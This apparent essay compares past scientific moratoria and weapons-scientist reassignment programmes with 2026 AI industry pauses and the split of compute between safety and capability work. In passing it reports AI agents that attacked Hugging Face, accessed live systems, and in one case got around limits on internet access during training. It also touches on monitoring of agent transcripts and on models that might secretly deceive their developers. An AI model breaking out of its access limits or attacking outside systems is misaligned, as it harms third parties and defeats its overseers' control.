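Researchers raised the risks of combining DNA from different organisms at a conference in 1973 and wrote to the National Academies. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until an international meeting could discuss them. These included giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. Nobody had been harmed, and Berg admitted that the delay would mean losing some worthwhile research.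 Sundaram writes that, as far as anyone knows, everyone complied.

The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met for three days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to match the precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk, to develop weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. The NIH had already set up an advisory committee on recombinant DNA, which held its first meeting the day after Asilomar ended. In June 1976 the NIH turned most of the recommendations into rules for everyone it funded.

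All this took very little of scientists' time, yet much of the world copied the resulting rules. The meeting took 150 people three days, or 450 working days, which is about two years of one person's work. Nobody seems to have counted the time spent on preparation, committees and risk experiments. If it came to 50 times as much, the total would be about 100 researcher-years, or 20 people working full time for five years.

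The risk experiments needed a few specialists for a few years. Roy Curtiss's laboratory in Alabama spent much of 1975 breeding a strain of *E. coli* that needed chemicals not found in the gut. In a maximum-containment laboratory, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria didn't infect the mice, and even the most infectious recombined DNA was far less infectious than the virus itself. Critics replied that tests of one virus in one animal couldn't settle the safety of a whole technology. They were right in principle, but years of routine work with no known outbreak supported the same conclusion as the experiments, and the NIH relaxed its rules in steps from 1979.

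The more lasting criticism is that the biologists chose to leave biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. The historian Charles Weiner complained that they had defined the issue as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means", without asking what the research was for or who might abuse it. Apart from the biologists, Asilomar's participants were a handful of lawyers, one bioethicist and a few journalists who had to hold back their reports. Sundaram asks whether the scientists were simply trying to head off stricter rules from outside. That was probably one of their motives, and biologists lobbied against several bills in Congress in 1977, none of which passed.

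The final statement from Asilomar didn't address warfare, which was a serious omission. Soviet biologists attended the conference while their government was secretly building a programme to apply the new methods to pathogens. A paragraph about weapons wouldn't have stopped that programme. But the biologists' rules dealt only with accidents, and many people later treated them as a general model for governing dangerous science.

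Because the NIH committee was permanent, it could take up gene therapy in the 1980s, by which time it had members from outside science. It reviewed the first approved trial in 1990. A meeting with a narrow agenda does less damage if it leaves behind a body that can later take up the subjects it left out.

Scientists quickly gained commercial interests in the field. Two of the letter's 11 signers, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had invented the basic method, and their universities applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the moratorium. Boyer co-founded Genentech, an early biotechnology company, in 1976. In early 1977, with several groups racing to clone the gene for insulin, a laboratory at Boyer's university used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH hadn't yet approved. The researchers destroyed the results, but the episode suggests that a moratorium would have been much harder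 to keep in 1977 than in 1974.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life have a mirror image, just as a left hand mirrors a right hand. In every known organism, proteins are made of left-handed building blocks and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make small mirror-image proteins, which are attractive as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some biologists hoped to build a whole bacterium from mirror-image molecules.

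In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, one made from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without setting off the usual defences. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't attack it either. In an accompanying technical report of about 300 pages, the scientists estimated that building one would take at least ten years.

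One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped after studying the risks. She is the clearest case here of a researcher who moved from development to risk work without being ordered to. She gave up less than an AI developer would, because her laboratory could go on building ordinary synthetic cells. The other authors included specialists in mirror-image chemistry, immunology and plant disease, and some worked in China.

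The scientists asked funders not to pay for any attempt to make mirror bacteria. Funders had little to give up, since few had ever supported one. Donors have since supported a small organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which helped arrange meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. That year UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells.

Biologists still disagree about how far mirror-image research should go. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could make mirror drugs much cheaper but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou builds mirror-image enzymes, has argued against halting research on the molecules themselves. This disagreement matters more than the apparent consensus about mirror bacteria, because it involves work that people are doing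 now and would have to give up.

### The AI employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that research. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* (2026) reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative.

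An early copy lists 1,171 signers. By 2 August the programmer Simon Willison had a count of 1,324. If all of them worked at the four frontier labs in Olson's column, which had just over 11,000 employees, they would be about 12% of the staff. The real share is lower because many came from Meta, other parts of Google and smaller companies. That is still a large number of people to sign anything about their employer's main business.

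Szilard's signers were mostly ordinary staff who wanted to reach a distant president, while the signers of this letter include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied by publication. OpenAI added on social media that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

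The companies could agree easily because the letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi admires this wording because people can sign even if they think it is too early to intervene or disagree about how bad the risks are. The drawback is that employees can sign and still go on training larger models.

The signers say that no company can risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found the same view among the industry's leaders. But companies that try to slow down together may break the law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that American courts could treat such an agreement as competitors restricting output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Someone has already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google on these grounds, according to the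 Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. The White House accord of September commits the companies to regular meetings about safety standards, which may give them some legal protection.

One result was a transfer of staff at Anthropic, which said in November that it had moved more than 100 employees from its core capability teams to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* (2026). If Olson's disputed figure of 119 safety staff was right, the move would nearly double their number within a few months, much faster than any training programme could. The company hasn't said how many of the transferred employees do ordinary computer security, or whether it has since filled their old posts.

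The letter may not be why Anthropic did this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already worried enough to sign, and the company had its own break-ins to deal with. In September he went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back some training. OpenAI paused some after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Holland & Knight, and La Nación reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next leading model by at least six weeks. It is less clear that progress has slowed. ETV Bharat reports that METR found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate is uncertain because much of the evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations. It also describes October, before Anthropic announced its new measures.

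thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predict text after their initial training, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed this as a measure of the pace of AI progress. An inspector could check such a number more easily than a promise to be careful. But much recent progress comes from later stages of training, so a company could respect a limit on this number and still improve its models quickly.

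Three members of the US House have drafted a SAFE AI Act, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the first bill to deal with pacing directly. The act would allow the American AI centre to limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and to require human oversight of automated research. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is a long time at the present speed of AI development. President Trump also opposes pacing. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass, but overriding a veto would take 67.

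Researchers can also put pressure on companies when they choose a job. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but suspects that some candidates mention safety mainly to fit in at Anthropic. Amodei also has an interest in telling this story, since it presents his company's recruiting success as a benefit for everyone. His claim is still plausible, because companies willing to pay millions for a researcher will want to know why one refused.

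### Timing, money and rival states

| | Atomic scientists | Recombinant DNA | Mirror life | AI employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the technology | Bomb almost finished | First experiments | At least ten years from a mirror bacterium | Products in wide use |
| Commercial stakes | Small | Small in 1974, large a few years later | Small, apart from drugs | Enormous |
| Rivalry between states | World war, then an arms race | Secret Soviet weapons programme | Little so far | Strong, mainly between the United States and China |
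| What the scientists themselves stopped | Nothing | Some experiments, for about seven months | Some work towards a mirror cell | Nothing through the letter |

The biologists in both cases acted early, when few people could do the dangerous work and hardly anyone earned a living from it. The number of laboratories matters because a moratorium can fail if a single one breaks it. If each laboratory has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that all comply is 82% with 20 laboratories and 13% with 200.

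AI is unusual in that the industry is huge but only a few companies can train the strongest models. Six companies would very likely keep a moratorium if each were as reliable as a biology laboratory in 1974. But if competition gives each a 30% chance of breaking it, the chance that all six comply is only 12%. What each company would lose by complying is therefore a bigger problem than the number of companies, and inspections or penalties would do more to address it than another letter.

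Scientists who act early also know less about the risks. Berg's group postponed some experiments that turned out to be fairly safe, and the mirror-life warning predicts the behaviour of an organism that nobody has made. A few months' delay cost little in 1974, but an AI company that stops for seven months may lose billions of dollars, so its managers will want much stronger evidence before they agree.

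Rivalry between states is the hardest obstacle, because scientists in one country can't see what happens in a closed laboratory in another. The Chinese scientists who co-wrote the mirror-life warning and the Soviet physicists at Pugwash were useful for this reason. *Pacing the Frontier* is an appeal to the US government from people who mostly work for American companies. Chinese researchers could publish a matching appeal to their own government, though at greater personal risk.

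The AI employees have one advantage over Szilard's colleagues, who worked under wartime military secrecy: they can resign and find another job within days. More than 700 OpenAI employees brought back Sam Altman in 2023 by threatening to resign. Nobody who signed the 2026 letter promised to do anything if the government ignored it. They could have promised, for example, to stop work on automated AI research once three-quarters of their counterparts at the other labs had made the same promise. Nobody would have to stop alone, and a government would find that promise harder to ignore than a request for tools.

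## Reassigning scientists when dangerous work stops

If employees at AI companies ever stopped working on automated research, they would still know how to do it. Governments face the same problem whenever they close a weapons programme. They can destroy a stockpile in a year or two, but the people who built it keep their skills. Many have spent decades on secret work that they can't show to a new employer, and they lose their salary and standing when the programme closes.

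When dangerous work stops, some of the scientists go into defence or civilian science, and others leave science. A few might sell what they know. A weapons physicist who opens a shop poses no danger, but the country may lack that expertise when it needs someone to inspect other countries' weapons.

The danger posed by former weapons scientists shrinks as their knowledge fades. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that bomb designers learn much of their craft from practice and from one another rather than from documents, so a country could lose these skills within a generation if nobody used them. Help for the scientists therefore matters most in the first few years, when their knowledge is fresh and they have just lost their income.

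### Fort Detrick after 1969

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme and limited the army to defensive research. The programme's main laboratory, Fort Detrick in Maryland, had roughly 600 scientists, doctors, vets and other graduates in the late 1960s, about 120 of them with doctorates. They knew how to grow pathogens in bulk and spread them as a fine mist.

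Nixon ended the US offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, before anyone had decided what to do with its laboratories at Fort Detrick. In October 1971 he went there to announce that part of the site would become a cancer research centre. The National Cancer Institute took over about 70 acres and more than 60 buildings, and Litton Bionetics began running the centre in 1972. Few scientists with families could wait two and a half years to find out whether they had a job, and the best qualified had the least reason to wait.

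Cancer was a sensible choice of subject, because many researchers then suspected that viruses caused a lot of human cancers, and Fort Detrick had rooms for handling viruses safely. The centre became a national laboratory that now employs more than 2,000 people. The most specialised building, a seven-storey tower the army had built for growing anthrax, was much harder to reuse and stood mostly idle until its demolition in 2003.

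A smaller group of scientists worked on defence. The US Army's medical institute for infectious diseases, founded at Fort Detrick early in 1969, stayed there to work on vaccines and treatments. William Patrick, who had led the work of turning germs into weapons, joined it and later advised the United Nations inspectors who looked for biological weapons in Iraq. There doesn't appear to be a count of how many of his colleagues also moved to defensive work, so the share of expertise that went into it is unknown.

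Fort Detrick's most useful legacy may have been laboratory safety. Its weapons work had infected more than 400 employees, and in response its safety staff developed sealed cabinets, air filters and training that few civilian laboratories had. Civilian biologists later adopted much of this, and the NIH used a sealed laboratory at Fort Detrick for its mouse tests of recombinant DNA.

The conversion also helped convince a rival that the Americans had stopped their weapons work, since such a promise is easier to believe when outsiders can visit the sites. In December 1991 a Soviet delegation toured Fort Detrick and other former weapons sites. One member, Kanatjan Alibekov, was deputy head of the secret Soviet programme, whose staff had long heard that the Americans had never stopped. He saw no sign of a weapons programme, and the next year he moved to the United States and described the Soviet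 one to American officials.

### Grants for Soviet weapons scientists

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of its weapons scientists lost their work or most of their pay, and Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire them. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) cites estimates that 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists had worked on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles, not counting junior staff and technicians.

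In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow to pay former Soviet weapons scientists for peaceful research. It began funding projects in 1994, and a sister centre in Ukraine followed a year later. By March 2001 the two centres had put $328.5 million, about half of it from the United States, into projects on subjects such as cancer drugs, reactor safety and cleaning up pollution.

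A team of scientists had to propose a project, and their own government had to approve it. Three American departments then checked that the work couldn't support weapons and that the institute wasn't helping a hostile country. Outside scientists judged the project's quality. The Americans wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of each team. The centres paid them $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day. The money went straight into the scientists' bank accounts, and their institutes got no more than 10% of a project's cost for overheads.

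A full-time scientist cost about $4,600 a year, at $21 a day for 220 working days. Employing every senior scientist full-time would have cost about $140 million a year if there were 30,000 of them, or $350 million if there were 75,000. The centres spent an average of about $45 million a year on projects. In 2000 about 6,500 senior scientists, or 9% to 22% of the total, worked on projects with American funding, most for only part of the year.

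The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) designed its grants to be part-time. The National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996) reports that about 12,500 people had received some pay by March 1996 and that a grant covered half of a researcher's time on average. At Arzamas-16, the closed city where Soviet physicists had designed their first atomic bomb, about 1,200 scientists spent half their time on ISTC projects. The council's committee approved of part-time grants because they spread the money widely and brought more people into contact with foreigners.

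GAO found that 75% of the senior scientists on American projects in 2000 worked on them for four and a half months or less, some for only a few days. Nobody checked what they did for the rest of the year. Auditors could examine the projects but had no right to ask about the scientists' time outside them.

### Whether the money changed careers

In 2002 and 2003, the political scientist Deborah Ball and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes to find out whether the grants made scientists less willing to work for hostile states. They report in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) that about a fifth would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq.

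Half the scientists had received a Western grant. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball, reports that 12% of these grant recipients were willing to go, compared with 25% of the other scientists. (With two equal groups, the average would be 18.5%, slightly below the 21% that the summary reports for the whole sample.) Scientists with only Russian grants were more willing to go than those with Western grants.

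Ball concluded that "the programs work". The difference between scientists who received grants and those who didn't is large, but it doesn't prove that the grants caused it. Western funders chose people with good projects and often with contacts abroad, who could hope for a job in Germany and had less reason to consider one in Iran. The 12% of respondents who were refused a grant would make a better comparison, but they were only about 70 people, and the summary combines them with those who never applied.

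The survey also missed some of the most important people because the atomic energy ministry refused to let researchers into its institutes. Among respondents, scientists with experience of weapons-related research were no more or less willing to leave than others. Saying that one might consider a job in Syria is also very different from moving there. The study was funded by the State Department's ISTC programme, which had an obvious interest in the answer.

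The evidence is stronger on whether money keeps people in science. In 1993 the financier George Soros gave $500, about a year's salary, to each of more than 26,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union. Any basic scientist with three papers in suitable journals since 1988 qualified by filling in a form. This crude rule let Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, separate the effect of the money from the effect of talent. A physicist with two papers from 1992 and one from 1988 would have qualified, while one with two papers from 1992 and one from 1987 would not. The two would probably be much alike otherwise, so a difference in their later careers is likely to come from the grant.

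Scientists just above the eligibility cut-off published about 0.4 more papers each between 1994 and 1997 than those just below it. Crossing the cut-off raised the chance of having a grant by only 15 percentage points, partly because many eligible people never applied. If those additional grants account for the whole difference, each scientist who received one published between two and three extra papers. Ganguli's main estimate is 1.9 extra papers, compared with the 1.7 papers published by a scientist who just missed the cut-off. The grants also raised the proportion of scientists still publishing between 1998 and 2002 by 40 percentage points, from about 50%.

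These are startling effects for $500, and scaling up from 15% of people magnifies any error. In a simpler comparison of scientists on either side of the cut-off, whether or not they took the money, the eligible ones published about 20% more a year. The journal version, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), still finds that the grants more than doubled publications for scientists near the cut-off and kept many of them in research.

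Outside Moscow, where there was little other money, the grant kept scientists in research. In Moscow it had no such effect, but it reduced emigration among those who kept publishing. A second grant went to the teams of scientists whose top papers had appeared in the most cited journals. It seems to have helped the team leaders emigrate, perhaps because they stayed productive enough for a foreign university to want them. A programme meant to keep experts at home could easily help them leave.

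Ganguli studied basic scientists, few of whom would have known how to make a weapon. She also counted people as staying in science only if they published, so someone who took a job in a secret weapons laboratory would appear to have left. Her study shows that a small, quick payment can keep scientists in research when there is hardly any other money, but it can't show that the payment kept anyone away from weapons work.

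The feared exodus of scientists to hostile states mostly didn't happen. In *Swords into Market Shares*, Schweitzer (2000) writes that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. The grants may have helped prevent sales, but ordinary jobs, family ties and the security services also helped. One team selling a working design could have done terrible harm, so the low number of sales doesn't prove that the grants were unnecessary.

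### Institutes that kept working on weapons

The main criticism of the grants is that they kept weapons institutes running. If an institute can't pay its staff, a foreign grant that covers half their salaries helps it keep them, and they can spend half their time on weapons.

Suppose an institute has 100 weapons scientists. Without grants, 60 leave and 40 stay, all working on weapons full time. With grants that pay everyone to spend half their time on other work, only 20 leave. The 80 who stay do as much weapons work as the 40 would have done, but the institute has twice as many experts to call on if the government wants more weapons later. Whether the grants do more good than harm depends on whether that is more dangerous than scientists leaving and helping other countries build weapons. In 1994 most Western officials worried more about Iran getting a bomb than about Russia improving the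 ones it already had, and they were probably right.

The National Research Council committee found no evidence that ISTC money itself paid for military work. It also pointed out that the centre had never meant to convert every weapons scientist to full-time civilian research. This was a fair defence of the ISTC in 1996, but it weakened as Russia recovered.

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined a similar programme run by the US Department of Energy, which claimed to have supported more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians. In the 97 projects with complete payment records, 54% of the 6,453 participants claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. About 15% were born in 1970 or later and were too young to have contributed much to Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes told GAO that the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, who might otherwise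 have gone to the West.

The programme was also supposed to create lasting private jobs. The department claimed 2,790 of them but relied on companies and institutes to report the numbers honestly. At one institute where it claimed 350 jobs, managers could account for only 160, most of them part-time. Creating these jobs was bound to be difficult because Russian weapons scientists had little experience of selling anything, and Russian industry had little money to buy new technology in the 1990s.

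In 2008 Congress discovered that some institutes with American grants were also working on Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (2011) quotes Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, who thought that supporting weapons institutes had probably undone any good the International Science and Technology Center had done. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general, replied that these institutes were a small threat compared with those in Iran and North Korea.

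By then Russia no longer wanted the money. In August 2010 it announced that it would leave the ISTC, and its ambassador in Washington said the mission was complete. The ISTC had made more than $850 million in grants, according to WMD Junction. Ryan's judgment seems harder to accept after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, though neither he nor the donors of the 1990s could have known what Russia would do.

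The grants also never reached some of the people who mattered most. Four biological institutes under the Russian defence ministry hadn't applied by 2001, and foreigners couldn't approach their staff without the government's consent. NDU Press (2023) notes that experts have long worried that Russia's illegal biological weapons work never stopped, and that in 2020 the United States restricted trade with three institutions it linked to such weapons. A voluntary programme attracts institutes willing to open up, and the most dangerous work may be going on in the others.

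### The AI pauses of 2026

The pauses at AI companies in 2026 were far smaller and shorter. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks and was prompted by its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says it also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. According to Press Trust of India, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and would resume training once it was confident in its new safeguards.

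Anthropic also paused some work after its own models' break-ins. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company says it stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the tests were about to restart under stricter rules.

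The same post disclosed that about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the move was temporary and came during an earlier security drive, so the pauses didn't cause it. Product engineers build the services that customers use, and most of them don't train new models, so the move probably delayed products more than it slowed capability research. Anthropic announced a separate transfer in November, which took more than 100 people from the core capability teams.

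Little is publicly known about what researchers at either company did during the pauses. Most of them probably analysed old results, wrote code and prepared the next run. If so, the pauses delayed training without freeing many of them for other work.

### A plan for moving people first

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has proposed deciding in advance where people should go. Its plan, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), came out about a week after the AI employees' letter. The government would first have to specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move computing power and talent away from the riskiest work.

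A company that stops dangerous AI work could move its scientists to spreading existing AI more widely, by running current models for more customers and building new applications like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It could also have them make further automation safer, either through research on the models themselves or by strengthening society's defences against attacks and engineered diseases.

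The think tank argues that thresholds could make agreement easier, because people who doubt that automation will greatly speed up AI lose little by accepting a limit they think nobody will reach. It also fears that governments that wait for a disaster will do something cruder, such as banning new data centres. Both arguments are good, but the plan's summary doesn't specify the thresholds or the size of the incentives, and it leaves guidelines on managing the risks to the thinly funded American AI centre.

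A bigger weakness is that the company can choose between applications and safety research. Applications earn money straight away, and many of its engineers already know how to build them, while safety research costs money and requires people to learn a new subject. Given the choice, a company will nearly always send most of its people to applications. That would take them off the riskiest work and could do a lot of good, in medicine for example. It would also bring in revenue for training the next model. If the government wants more safety research, it will have to reward it more generously than applications.

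### When the employer is a company

A paused AI company still has customers and can usually keep paying its staff, so its researchers don't face the poverty that made Western governments worry about Soviet physicists. Supporting them with grants like those the International Science and Technology Center gave former Soviet scientists would also be far more expensive. Matching the average of $1.5 million a year that OpenAI's staff receive in shares would cost $1.5 billion a year for 1,000 researchers, or about 325 times as much per person as the Center paid for a full year of work.

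AI researchers can take their knowledge to a competitor much more easily than nuclear weapons scientists could sell secrets to Iran. A physicist who left Arzamas-16 for Tehran had to get out of a closed city, and probably past the security services, while an AI researcher who is bored during a pause may only have to change jobs within San Francisco. If one lab stops for a year and a fifth of its 500 researchers leave for labs that haven't stopped, its less cautious rivals gain 100 experienced people. This is a strong reason for companies to pause together.

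Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some of its British staff not to work for a competitor for up to a year after leaving. It did this to protect its secrets, but the same kind of contract could keep researchers from joining rival projects during a pause in AI development. California, where most frontier AI labs are, doesn't enforce such agreements.

Short pauses leave little time for useful work on a new subject, because people who change subject are slow at first. If a developer needs four weeks to become useful on a safety problem, a six-week pause leaves two weeks of useful work, or a third of the time. A six-month pause leaves 22 weeks out of 26. During a two-week pause, it makes more sense for developers to help with problems they already understand, such as finding out why their own model escaped its restrictions. Companies could list such tasks before a pause to avoid a gap like the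 one at Fort Detrick, where the new jobs came years after the work stopped.

Scientists reassigned part-time can keep doing risky work on their other days, and AI companies present much the same problem. A company can move 100 developers to safety work for three days a week and have them train models on the other two, and an outsider who reads the announcement won't know. Auditors would need to see all of a person's work, which the Soviet agreements didn't allow. They would also need to check that the people who moved had been doing the risky research before, since more than half of those in the Department of Energy's sample claimed no weapons experience.

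Lending staff, like giving scientists at a weapons institute half-time grants, is also easy to reverse. This makes developers more willing to move, and it isn't a problem if the pause is meant to end once the company fixes a fault. If the pause is meant to last, permanent posts with their own managers would be better, because a temporary recruit's career still depends on the old team.

Somebody also has to decide when a reassignment should end. The US State Department had written criteria for when a Soviet institute no longer needed its help, such as whether it paid salaries regularly and could attract other funding. The Department of Energy had no such criteria, and in 2007 it was still paying for 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered ready to manage alone. An AI company is more likely to make the opposite mistake and send its developers back too early, because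 every week of a pause costs it money. OpenAI's condition for resuming was its own confidence in its safeguards. It would be better to write the criteria before the pause begins and let an outside evaluator decide whether the company has met them.

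## Dividing computing power when AI does the research

A developer who moves into safety research needs weeks or months to become useful, and a student needs years. An AI system that can do research needs no such training, and a lab can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that the copies could also work around the clock and much faster than people. A lab with 10,000 copies working on stronger models could move half of them to safety problems one afternoon and move them back the next day.

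When AI does the research, doctoral places and supervisors matter less and compute matters more, because every copy of a model runs on chips that could be serving customers or training the next model. Human judgement also stays scarce, because people must still choose the problems and decide whether the answers are right. Anthropic has described a future in which models can fully improve themselves. Available compute would then set the pace of progress almost entirely, and people would mostly oversee and verify, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*.

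Anthropic rates its research on a scale from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with AI working entirely alone. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 the company's model, Claude, "led" 26% of the work, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the work had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves, were doing research and engineering at any one time. Human attention is already scarce. The company's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week for a second automated check, and people see about 50 of them.

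### What Anthropic's chips did in one week

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Between 13 and 20 July, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety. Safety's share was about 12% in the part of that research that AI drove. Both shares are below the 20% that OpenAI once promised, though OpenAI's promise covered a different pool of chips.

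A large training run uses an enormous number of chips even if few agents are involved, so it probably lowers safety's share of the total more than its share of the AI-driven part. The difference between 6% and 12% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's agents prioritize safety more than its people do.

Safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Some of this work, such as testing whether a new model follows instructions, also helps the product teams. Suppose a lab spends 6% of its research compute on clearly safety work and another 10% on mixed work. Safety's share is 6% if the lab leaves out the mixed work, 11% if it counts half of it, and 16% if it counts all of it. Anthropic calls its figures conservative, which suggests that it left out most of the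 mixed work.

Compute also understates work that depends mainly on people, as the company acknowledges in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If a lab has 100 safety researchers and 900 developers, and each safety researcher uses half as much compute as a developer, safety has 10% of the staff but only 5.3% of the compute. The sample also covers only one week, and a big training run that week could halve safety's share even if safety researchers kept all their chips.

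### Agents as safety researchers

Some of the agents' safety work is already good. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine agents worked on an open-ended safety problem. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings in a forum. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that they worked a total of 800 hours, used about $18,000 of compute and recovered 97% of the "performance gap". Two human researchers who spent a week on the problem recovered 23%.

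This measure comes from research on whether a weak AI model can train a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. Suppose the weak model scores 60 on a test and the strong model scores 80 after training on correct answers, a gap of 20 points. The strong model is then trained only on the weak model's answers, some of which are wrong. If it scores 79.4, it has recovered 97% of the gap, while a score of 64.6 means it has recovered 23%.

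The agents cost $22.50 an hour. At METR's top advertised salary of $503,000 a year, two people working a 40-hour week each would cost about $20,000, so the agents achieved about four times as much for a similar sum. But they had ten times as many working hours, and people had chosen the problem and how to score it. An agent with a reliable score can try hundreds of ideas and keep whichever does best, but researchers have no such score for whether a model is secretly planning to deceive its developers.

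AI systems are also good at repeating published research when they have the original code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says they succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the standard test fifteen months later. This too is work with a known answer. When Anthropic examined the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website, it found that automated review would have caught only about a third, leaving people to find the rest.

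### How much faster Anthropic has become

METR spent 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees for its November study of how AI speeds up the company's research. It estimates that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

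On Anthropic's own index of test results, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's description of this as roughly two years of historical progress in one year. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other labs' models.

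METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, that estimate implies it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. The index could exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR saw nothing that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

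One reason to take the finding seriously is that METR's staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He adds that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Thezvi himself wasn't surprised.

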